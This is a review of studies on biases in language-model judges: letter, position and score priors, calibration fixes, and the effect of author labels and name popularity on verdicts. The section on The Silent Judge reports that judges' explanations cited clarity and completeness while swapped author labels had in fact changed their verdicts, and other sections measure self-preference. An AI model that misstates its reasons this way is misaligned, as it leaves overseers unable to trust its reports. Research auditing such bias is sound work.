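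With a 5% sample and four options, PriDe takes only 1.15 times as much computation as ordinary testing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it lowered the average spread of recalls by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Rotating the options on every question takes four times as much computation as ordinary testing, and it lowered the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The larger gain in accuracy probably comes partly from combining four predictions, as well as from removing bias.

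PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, as removing a modest prior should. It could also increase bias in a model that had little, as when Llama-2-70B's spread on MMLU rose from 4.1 to 5.7 points.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, adapted the idea to pairwise judges and relaxed the assumption that the prior multiplies the belief. They look for a function g that converts the judge's probability for A into a corrected probability. To find it, they show the judge each pair in three arrangements and record the probability of A each time:

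- s₀: the original prompt, with answer X labelled A and placed first.
- s₁: X is still A, but the two answers have swapped positions.
- s₂: the answers stay in place, but the letters have swapped, so Y is now A.

The method chooses g to make the following quantity as small as possible, summed over the pairs:

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

The term with g(s₀) + g(s₂) penalises a judge whose preference follows the letter. If A gets 0.7 when it labels X, it should get 0.3 when it labels Y. The term with g(s₁) penalises a change in probability when only the positions change. Both terms would be zero if g always returned 0.5, so the λ term rewards a judge for giving A different probabilities when it labels X and when it labels Y.

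CalibraEval doesn't need to be given correct verdicts, but it does assume that g preserves order, so a higher raw probability for A never gives a lower corrected one. Since g depends only on that probability, it makes the same correction to any two pairs with the same raw value and can't correct for bias that depends on what the answers contain. A judge whose verdicts agree across arrangements can still be inaccurate, because it may consistently prefer the worse answer.

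Li and colleagues tested six models on three sets of answer pairs. They measured agreement across arrangements with kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | PriDe | CalibraEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.7 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen-72B | 77.5 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 80.0 |
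| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 78.5 |

Contextual calibration lowered average agreement for all six judges, so a judge's response to a blank input seems to be a poor guide to how it treats letters when comparing real answers. CalibraEval helped the weaker judges most and made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Gains in accuracy were modest, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's rising from 65.3% to 67.1% on RewardBench.

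In an additional test on the same benchmark, correcting only for letter swaps raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's kappa from 20.1 to 26.8, correcting only for position swaps raised it to 27.4, and correcting for both raised it to 32.0. Position mattered about as much as the letter for this judge, whereas Zheng and colleagues found a different balance on exam questions.

### How consistent are recent judges?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the leading models at the time. The table shows how far each judge's rate of choosing A was from 50% on MT-Bench. It also shows how often swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's verdict on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct.

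| Judge | Lean on MT-Bench (points) | Verdict changed, MT-Bench | Verdict changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.4 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

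The best judges were much more consistent than the small ones, but consistency did not improve steadily with newer models. Kimi K2.5 had almost no overall lean, yet it changed its verdict on about a tenth of pairs. Its changes must have favoured A and B about equally, which looks more like instability than a preference. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdict when given the same prompt again, but it had the strongest lean of all. Running a judge several times therefore reveals little about its bias unless the order changes too.

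The researchers suppressed or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason at length.

Results for one model can also differ widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned by only 4.1 points in these tests on MT-Bench. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, Zhang and colleagues estimated its preference for the second summary at 2.35 on the log-odds scale, which means it would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time. Of 908 pairs that showed bias, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794, and whichever came first in only one. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a preference of 0.11.

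The position GPT-4o-mini favoured differed between studies. Zhang and colleagues found it preferred the second summary by 0.57. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won the majority of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the result would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024). On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the model chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs. A correction estimated on one task may therefore be too small for another, or in the wrong direction.

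### Preferences among scores

A pointwise judge sees only one answer, so there is no answer order to swap, but it still chooses from a list of scores. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that judges' ratings of news summaries were skewed. They also found anchoring, where one rating influences another, when a judge rated several qualities together. The skew does not prove that judges prefer particular numbers, because most of the summaries might deserve similar scores.

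Rearranging the rubric, the list that explains what each score means, gives better evidence. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposed varying the order of the scores, the symbols used for them, and the score attached to an example answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied order with six open judges in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would choose each position 20% of the time.

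On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. When a rubric runs from 1 to 5, a preference for the last position cannot be distinguished from a preference for the number 5. The same is true of the first position and the letter A in pairwise judging.

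These shifts can matter when developers use scores to pick the best of several answers. Reordering the rubric changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging scores over different orders improved agreement with human ratings mainly for the judges with strong biases. For those judges, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale so that 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent", then subtracted each score from 6 to convert it back. A judge that gives an answer 4 on the ordinary scale should give it 2 on the reversed one. If it gives 4 both times, the reversed score converts to 2, which disagrees with the original 4.

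A judge's scores can differ even between two identical runs, so the researchers measured how much lower agreement was after reversal than between identical runs. On SummEval, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time in identical runs and 80.8% after reversal, a drop of 16.9 points. The drop was 4.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 24.9 for GPT-4o-mini. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations.

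So the number itself affects the score, but a prior for certain digits is only one possible reason. The judges' training data presumably includes many reviews in which 5 is good and 1 is bad. A reversed scale conflicts with that association and is also harder to follow. The proposed remedy, averaging the ordinary score with the converted one, works like order averaging. If a judge always outputs the same number k, the average is (k + (6 − k))/2 = 3 for any k. This removes the preference, but the averaged score contains no information about the answer.

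*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to measure number preferences directly. It asks the judge for a random number within the scoring range, using many wordings, then averages the probabilities the judge gives each number and treats the result as the judge's prior. One version puts the task instructions before the request, in case the preference depends on the task. The approach resembles contextual calibration and has a similar weakness, since the numbers a model favours when asked for a random one may not be those it favours when grading an essay.

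### Using the whole verdict distribution

If a judge overuses a score, many pairs of answers will tie, but the probabilities the judge assigns to each score can still distinguish them. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer Y a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the mean is 7.4 for X and 6.6 for Y.

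Wang and colleagues compared these two methods with four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without writing any reasoning, the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. However, the mean doesn't remove a preference for a particular number, because it also moves towards the favoured score.

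Asking the judge to reason first narrows the distribution of its scores, because the judge settles on one line of argument and then gives a score that fits it. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers took the mean of a judge's scores, leaving out the reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Smaller models often needed to reason when they chose directly between two answers.

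Reasoning also made severe position bias more common. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-4o gave when it judged the same two answers in each order. On RewardBench, the average gap was about the same with reasoning (0.086) as without it (0.087). But the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without.

If every gap were either 0 or 1, the average gap and the average squared gap would be equal. After reasoning, the two averages were nearly equal, so almost all the disagreements must have been complete reversals. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives about 0.5 and leaves little sign of which answer the judge preferred. These experiments used short explanations from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the results may differ for longer reasoning in newer models.

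### Does token frequency explain these preferences?

Judges' preferences for letters, positions and scores are well established, but none of these experiments shows that raw token frequency causes them. Zheng and colleagues give the strongest evidence for a letter prior and some of the best evidence against a simple frequency explanation. If a letter's frequency in training text determined the preference, models trained on the same text should favour the same letters, but they found no consistent pattern among the four original Llama models or among the three Llama 2 models.

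Word frequency also doesn't reliably predict which letter a model prefers. "A" is one of the most common words in English, so if raw frequency explained the preferences, most models should favour it. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, Llama-30B chose A most often, at 34.6%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose C most often, at 32.3%, and A only 22.5% of the time. Preferences sometimes changed with the prompt. Llama-30B avoided C when the prompt had no worked examples but favoured it when there were five. Putting the same four letters in brackets increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's spread on MMLU from 5.5 to 8.1 points.

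Frequency could still matter in a narrower sense, such as how often C is the correct answer in the exams a model has read. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the content and order of the training data interact with model size and other settings. That would explain why related models differ, but it is speculation. They did not compare the models' preferences with counts from any training text.

A frequency explanation has even less support for position, since GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in one study and the second in another. The reversed-scale results for scores fit a learned link between high numbers and praise at least as well as they fit a preference for common digits. A direct test would label the same answers with common and rare symbols, use a model whose training text is public, and check whether the bias follows how often each symbol appears in that text. Li and colleagues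 tried the labels A/B, a/b, Alice/Bob and X/Y, but only to see whether their correction worked with each.

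## Do labels naming the author change the verdict?

A judge's prompt may state who wrote an answer. Researchers test the effect of this label by keeping the text fixed and changing only the stated author, so any consistent change in the verdict must come from the label. The test is better at showing whether labels matter than why. A famous name may sway a judge because of its frequency in the training data or its reputation, or because it is the judge's own name.

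### Self-labels and other-labels

The most carefully controlled experiment is in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026), and it used no names. It started with a pool of 200 "narrative constraints", single sentences that each describe an event, character, setting or style. Ten models each picked 20 constraints as the most useful for one story, without writing the story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 sets.

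Every set is picked from the same pre-written sentences, so a judge cannot recognise an author by vocabulary or phrasing. The models' selections still differed enough that a simple classifier, which compared each set with the most similar others, correctly identified the model behind 50.7% of sets, against 10% by chance.

The same ten models first judged all 300 sets blind, with scores from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story has a point) and "dimensionality" (whether its elements depend on one another). Seven of the ten gave their own sets a higher average. Some of this was deserved. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge ranked them highly too. The researchers therefore fitted a regression:

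score = constant + β × (1 if the set is the judge's own) + judge effect + picker effect + set effect

The judge effect accounts for strictness, and the picker and set effects account for quality, so β measures self-preference. It was 0.18 with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave most sets one of two adjacent scores. A judge that barely distinguishes between sets can appear to favour itself, because if its own sets are weak, it still rates them like everyone else's, and this leniency shows up in β as self-preference.

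The paper's statement that blind self-preference "disappears" is slightly too strong. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let self-preference vary by judge, the average was again 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The judges showed no reliable shared self-preference, but they differed widely.

In the second experiment, the prompt described each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets with nearly equal blind scores, one set from the judge itself and one from another model. The judge then rated every set under both labels. Its own sets averaged 4.92 with the self-label and 4.50 with the other-label, while other models' sets averaged 4.91 and 4.48. Sets therefore scored about 0.43 points higher with the self-label than with the other-label, whether the label was true or false.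 The two sources scored alike because the researchers had matched them, but the matching did not guarantee that the label would affect both equally.

The table compares each judge's labelled scores with its blind ones. The first column shows how much higher each judge rated its own sets in the blind test, before any adjustment for quality.

| Judge | Blind gap, own minus others | Change with self-label | Change with other-label |
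|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

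All ten judges scored self-labelled sets above other-labelled ones. Compared with the blind prompt, the self-label raised scores by 0.15 on average and the other-label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap was a penalty for other models. But the blind prompt had no source statement, and Llama's scores fell under both labels, so some of the penalty may be a reaction to any mention of a source.

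Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so its effect depended on the criterion being scored.

Telling a model that it wrote a statement doesn't always make it agree more. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, under ten attributions. Three of the four agreed less when told they had written the statement than when no author was named. Agreement with no author named was already above 90%, which left little room for a self-label to raise it but doesn't explain why it fell.

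### Famous model names

Real model names have reputations that labels such as "your own" and "another model's" lack. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three models then judged the 30 posts with no labels, with true labels and with two arrangements of false labels. They voted for the best post on each title and rated the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

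Posts did better when labelled "Claude" and worse when labelled "Gemini", whichever model wrote them. Gemini gave its own posts 45.3% of its votes blind, 11.3% under their true label and 51.4% when they were labelled "Claude". Claude gave its own posts 46.7% of its votes blind, 60% under their true label and 18.5% when they were labelled "Gemini". Ratings moved much less than votes, by at most 12 percentage points, possibly because a small change in rating can change which of three similar posts comes first.

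Saraf and colleagues also write that judges favoured posts labelled as their own. Their examples don't support this, since Gemini heavily penalised posts labelled with its own name. The reputation of the named model fits the examples better, although ten titles are a small sample and the paper gives no margins of error.

### Human, expert and AI labels

Many studies use broader labels. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of everyday explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, all written by people. A sentence after each pair stated a source or date for each text, and the researchers then swapped these labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it had the first-named label than when it had the second. Each dataset had 100 pairs, so each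 point is a net change of one verdict.

| Labels | GPT-4o, ELI5 | GPT-4o, LitBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert / unknown | 18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Human / unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human / LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM / unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

The paper reports that the labels rank in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. Every difference fits that order, but several amount to only three to five verdicts, and the expert and human labels were never compared directly. The date effect is large for GPT-4o, though it is partly rational for ELI5, since a factual explanation from 1950 could well be out of date.

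None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited clarity, completeness and similar qualities, even where swapping the labels had changed the verdict. The prompt partly encouraged this by asking for the choice before the reason, so the reason could not have influenced the choice. For ELI5, it also told the judge to consider correctness and clarity. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect that swapping the labels revealed.

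Other studies have also found a preference for human labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, found it among 13 models judging literary style. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, had eight judges rate the trustworthiness of answers to 150 health questions, and all eight rated answers as more trustworthy when they were labeled "human" instead of "AI".

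The effect of a label seems to depend on the criterion being judged. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logical accuracy of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, people gave the fallacious comments 3.35 if the label said a human had written them, 2.53 if it said AI and 2.40 with no label. The models' ratings barely changed, and no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Authorship has no bearing on whether a comment's logic is sound, but it is reasonable to consider when deciding whether to trust medical advice.

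### Meaning or mere presence?

A label might change a verdict because of what it means or just because it adds something to the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) generated two summaries of each document with the same language model, then labelled one "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called more than 90 of them ties. Five small judge models picked a winner in each of 1,000 pairs. The table shows how often they picked summary 1.

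| Judge | No labels | "LLM" on summary 1 | "LLM" on summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the jump from the first column to the second came from adding labels of any kind, though the paper interprets it as bias towards the LLM label. A judge that favoured this label should have switched to summary 2 when the label moved there, and none did. The meaning of the label accounts for at most 20 points (Gemma) and for nothing in three of the judges. It is unclear why adding labels had such an effect, since the researchers say they randomised the order of the summaries. When they put the two labels on identical texts, the judges declared a tie at least 97% of the time.

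Tapwal and colleagues also tested a prompt that makes the judge write notes with supporting quotations before scoring. With this prompt, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties under every labelling, which is close to the human verdict. The prompt may work less well on pairs that differ in quality, where a tie would be a mistake.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a label's meaning matters, or only its presence, by using a placebo label in the same format that read "[TAG]" instead of "human" or "AI". In open models, they measured the judge's uncertainty by how evenly it spread probability over the five scores. Uncertainty was highest under the AI label and about equal under the human label and the placebo, so the meaning of "AI" caused the difference. The placebo also received the most attention inside the models, which suggests that heavy attention to a label is a poor sign of trust in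 it.

### Effects that depend on the document

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested a subtler cue, the filename. Three judges scored the writing quality of four unpublished texts by Popov from 0 to 10, under filenames such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored each text under each filename 152 times, enough to detect even tiny average effects.

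The average effects were small. Filenames naming an AI model changed the score by −0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon and +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with the neutral and "Sergey" filenames. The effects on single documents were sometimes much larger. Claude scored an economics exam answer 0.75 higher under its own name than under rival models' names, but it scored a book extract 0.56 lower and an article on chess 0.49 lower. The difference for the fourth document was −0.09, so the average across all four was only −0.10.

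A second study used 90 texts written by the three model families, with 12 repetitions. This time all three judges scored files with AI names 0.11 to 0.13 below those with human names. Popov divided the variation caused by labels into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a context-specific part. The persistent part was 64% of the total for GPT, 63% for Gemini and 18% for Claude. On these figures the context-specific part was larger only for Claude, although the paper describes it as at least as big as the persistent part.

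The label's effect also depended on how the file reached the judge. Claude's own name raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 in a small exploratory test with uploaded files.

### Reputation or familiarity?

None of these experiments shows that the frequency of a name changes a verdict, and several results are hard to explain by frequency. The self-label and other-label contain no name, yet the self-label raised novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores. "ChatGPT" is presumably the most common of the three chatbot names in text about AI, but the "Claude" label helped most.

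The strongest evidence for learned associations comes from Germani and Spitale. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 on international relations, but raised it by 1 point on the war in Gaza. The model gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when its author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. "China" is equally common whatever the topic, so a preference for common words cannot explain a change of direction. (This judge, unlike those in *The Silent Judge*, did refer to the label in its reasoning.)

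Familiarity could still contribute. A simple prior for a name would shift the verdict on every document in the same direction, so it could explain some of the persistent effect that Popov measured, but it could hardly explain the reversals between documents. Familiarity is also connected to reputation, because a model can only learn a name's reputation from text that mentions it. The experiments with model names used only famous ones, so they provide no comparison between a familiar author and an unfamiliar one.

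Researchers could test the effect of a name's frequency directly by using invented authors. They could continue training an open base model on text in which some of the names never appear, some appear 100 times and some appear 10,000 times. The names should be similar in length and suggest no particular nationality, and they should swap frequencies between copies of the model so that any effect of a name's sound cancels out. At each frequency above zero, some names would appear in praise, some in criticism and some in neutral contexts such as attendance lists. The trained models would then judge identical answers labeled with each name.

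If familiarity matters by itself, scores should rise with exposure even for the neutral names. If only reputation matters, more exposure should raise scores for praised authors, lower them for criticised ones, and leave those for neutral names unchanged. If both matter, the neutral names would measure the effect of familiarity, and the gap between praised and criticised names would measure the effect of reputation. Frequent mention may itself suggest importance, so the neutral contexts would have to be very dull.

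### When hiding the label is enough

An evaluator can remove a label's influence by removing the label, even without knowing whether that influence came from reputation or frequency. Labels can appear in filenames, metadata and signatures, so the evaluator needs to check those as well as the prompt. Popov suggests scrambling metadata before the judge sees a document. Giving every document the same label is less safe, because the same label can raise one text's score and lower another's. When a model reviews its own draft in the conversation where it wrote it, the history labels the draft as its own. Reviewing the draft in a new conversation avoids this.

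Hiding labels is enough if the text gives no other sign of its source, or if the judge doesn't respond to such signs. The narrative constraints came close to this, and blind judges showed no reliable shared self-preference, but the results differed for ordinary prose. In Popov's second study, under the neutral filename, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 higher than the judge's general strictness and the writer's general quality would predict, Gemini 0.55 higher, and Claude 0.28 lower. For GPT and Gemini, these gaps were several times larger than the effects of putting the judge's own name on its own text (0.02 and 0.16). Sun and colleagues' health judges also trusted GPT-4o's answers more than those of human professionals, whichever label the answers carried.

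These gaps may come from style, wording that is more predictable to the judge, or real qualities of its own family's texts, so they don't prove that the judge recognises the author. Rewriting every answer in a common style could remove some of the clues to authorship, but might also change the quality. The research-proposal test can't show whether the rewriting worked, because the researchers again compared proposals with similar blind scores, and that alone would make the true source appear not to matter.

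## Do comparisons favour the more familiar name?

Language models often compare things identified mainly by name, such as two companies, two cities or two job candidates with similar records. A name that was common in training could give the thing it belongs to an advantage, much as a famous author's name might help a text. Factual questions are a good way to test this because the right answer doesn't depend on taste.

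### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such questions to ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered ten attributes: river length, mountain height, building height, city population, country population, stadium capacity, university enrolment, people's social media followings, chilli pepper heat and the atomic numbers of elements. Most attributes had about 1,000 items, chosen from those with the most page views. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller item.

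The researchers also asked each model for the numbers themselves, such as each river's length in kilometres. They could then check whether the model's direct choice agreed with its numbers, and which was right more often.

Ranking items by the numbers the models gave was right substantially more often than having the models choose directly. The smallest models' direct choices were barely better than guessing. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave numbers that ranked items more accurately than those of some much bigger models, yet their direct choices were poor, so lack of knowledge can't explain their errors. The gap between the two methods may be slightly overstated, because when a reply contained several numbers, the researchers kept the one closest to the truth.

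### Separating popularity from knowledge

Popularity is hard to isolate, because some things are famous for being large. People remember Mount Everest because it is the highest mountain. Lehmann and colleagues therefore recorded four yes-or-no features of every comparison:

- **Popularity:** the larger item has more page views.
- **Order:** the larger item comes first in the prompt.
- **Co-occurrence:** the larger item's name is more closely associated with words such as "longest" than the smaller item's name is. The measure comes from word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based largely on the words that appear near them.
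- **Internal knowledge:** the model's own numbers put the two items in the right order.

These features make 16 combinations. For each model and wording, the researchers kept an equal number of comparisons from every combination. In this balanced set, the more popular item is the larger one exactly half the time, whatever the other three features are. For Llama-3-8B, balancing left 4,224 of 18,237 comparisons of rivers and only 96 of 4,699 comparisons of countries.

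The researchers measured each feature's effect with a risk ratio:

RR = P(correct | feature present) / P(correct | feature absent)

If a model is right 60% of the time when the more popular river is longer and 50% of the time when it is shorter, the risk ratio for popularity is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means popularity has no effect. A model with accuracies of 90% and 80% has the same ten-point gap but a ratio of 1.125, so the ratios of strong and weak models are not directly comparable.

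Popularity had a risk ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25, and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15. Both effects appeared at every model size. Order was the strongest of the three surface cues for every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. The ratio for internal knowledge grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models.

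The popularity result is less secure than the order result. Balancing removes the influence of the four recorded features but not of other factors, such as how much the two items differ. If the famous river is usually much longer or only slightly shorter than the other, questions where it is the longer river are easier. The internal-knowledge feature records only whether the model's ranking is right, so it would not capture this. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that a hidden factor could explain the popularity and co-occurrence effects if it were associated with both the cue and correct answers by a risk ratio of roughly 1.1 to 1.6. To explain the order effect in Qwen3-1.7B, the ratio would have to be 3.28.

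### Why models ignore numbers they know

A model that answers directly has to produce a name without first writing down either number. The experiment shows which information best predicts that choice, but not what happens inside the model. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's choices, using only popularity, co-occurrence and position. For the smallest language models, the statistical model predicted the choices better than the language model's own numbers did. The test somewhat favoured the surface cues, because the researchers fitted them to the choices but used the numbers unadjusted.

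Larger models relied on their numbers more selectively. When the numbers and the surface cues favoured different items, models with 32 billion parameters followed the numbers in cases where the gap between the two items' numbers was wider, by about 0.79 standard deviations, than in cases where they followed the cues. In models with 1 billion parameters, the gap hardly differed between the two kinds of case (0.04). The larger models also tended to follow surface cues when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the question.

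Favouring the more familiar name is often sensible. If a model estimates two rivers at 250 km and 260 km, and either estimate could be wrong by 100 km, ranking them by estimate is little better than chance, and fame may be a better guide. If the estimates are 250 km and 2,500 km, the model should rely on them. Small models showed little sign of making this distinction, which explains how some of them could make good estimates and still choose badly.

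### What written reasoning changes

Lehmann and colleagues repeated the test with three Qwen3 models that could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by almost as much. In the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, popularity and co-occurrence mattered about as much as before, and order still had a large effect.

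The models did not simply look up two numbers and compare them. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis. Its second figure for Mount Davis was closer to the true height of 979 metres, but still far off. In many other cases, the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then write numbers that supported it.

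Written reasoning helped much less in a test with multiple-choice questions. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, 2026) kept each question and its correct answer fixed and changed the popularity of the three wrong options. In the "popular trap", every wrong option had more Wikipedia page views than the correct one. Asking the model to reason step by step, or warning it about the bias, raised accuracy in the trap by no more than 4 points.

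That small gain may only mean there was little popularity bias to remove. The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 between being correct and choosing a popular option, but the trap makes a strong negative correlation almost inevitable, because every wrong answer is a more popular option. A better test compares accuracy in the trap with accuracy in a control condition, where every wrong option is less popular than the correct one. The table makes this comparison for multi-step questions.

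| Model | Wrong options less popular | Wrong options more popular |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 55.4% |

The four small models did no worse in the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous wrong answer can be easy to rule out if it has little to do with the question. However, the same four models lost 3 to 6 points when the wrong options were one very popular answer and two moderately popular ones, rather than randomly chosen answers. Claude and Gemini lost about 9 points in the trap. It is unclear why popularity hurt the stronger models more. The reasoning model o1-mini lost 5.6 points compared with random options, slightly less than Claude (6.4) and Gemini (7.4), so reasoning may have helped a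 little.

The paper's correction lowers the probability of popular options and raised accuracy in the trap by 21 to 34 points for four open models. This gain is hard to interpret, because a rule that always chose the least popular option would score 100% there.

### Counting names in the training text

Page views are only a proxy for how often a name occurs in training. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted the names directly. They used two OLMo models (7 billion and 32 billion parameters), whose training text is public, and searched all 7.4 trillion tokens for people, places, organisations, works of art and products. From 5,000 randomly chosen items of each type, they kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000.

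The models scored each item's popularity from 0 to 1,000, averaged over three attempts, and also chose the more popular of two items. The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking from each method and the ranking by number of mentions, averaged over the five types. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

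| Ranking | All items | Fewest mentions | Most mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 7B, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

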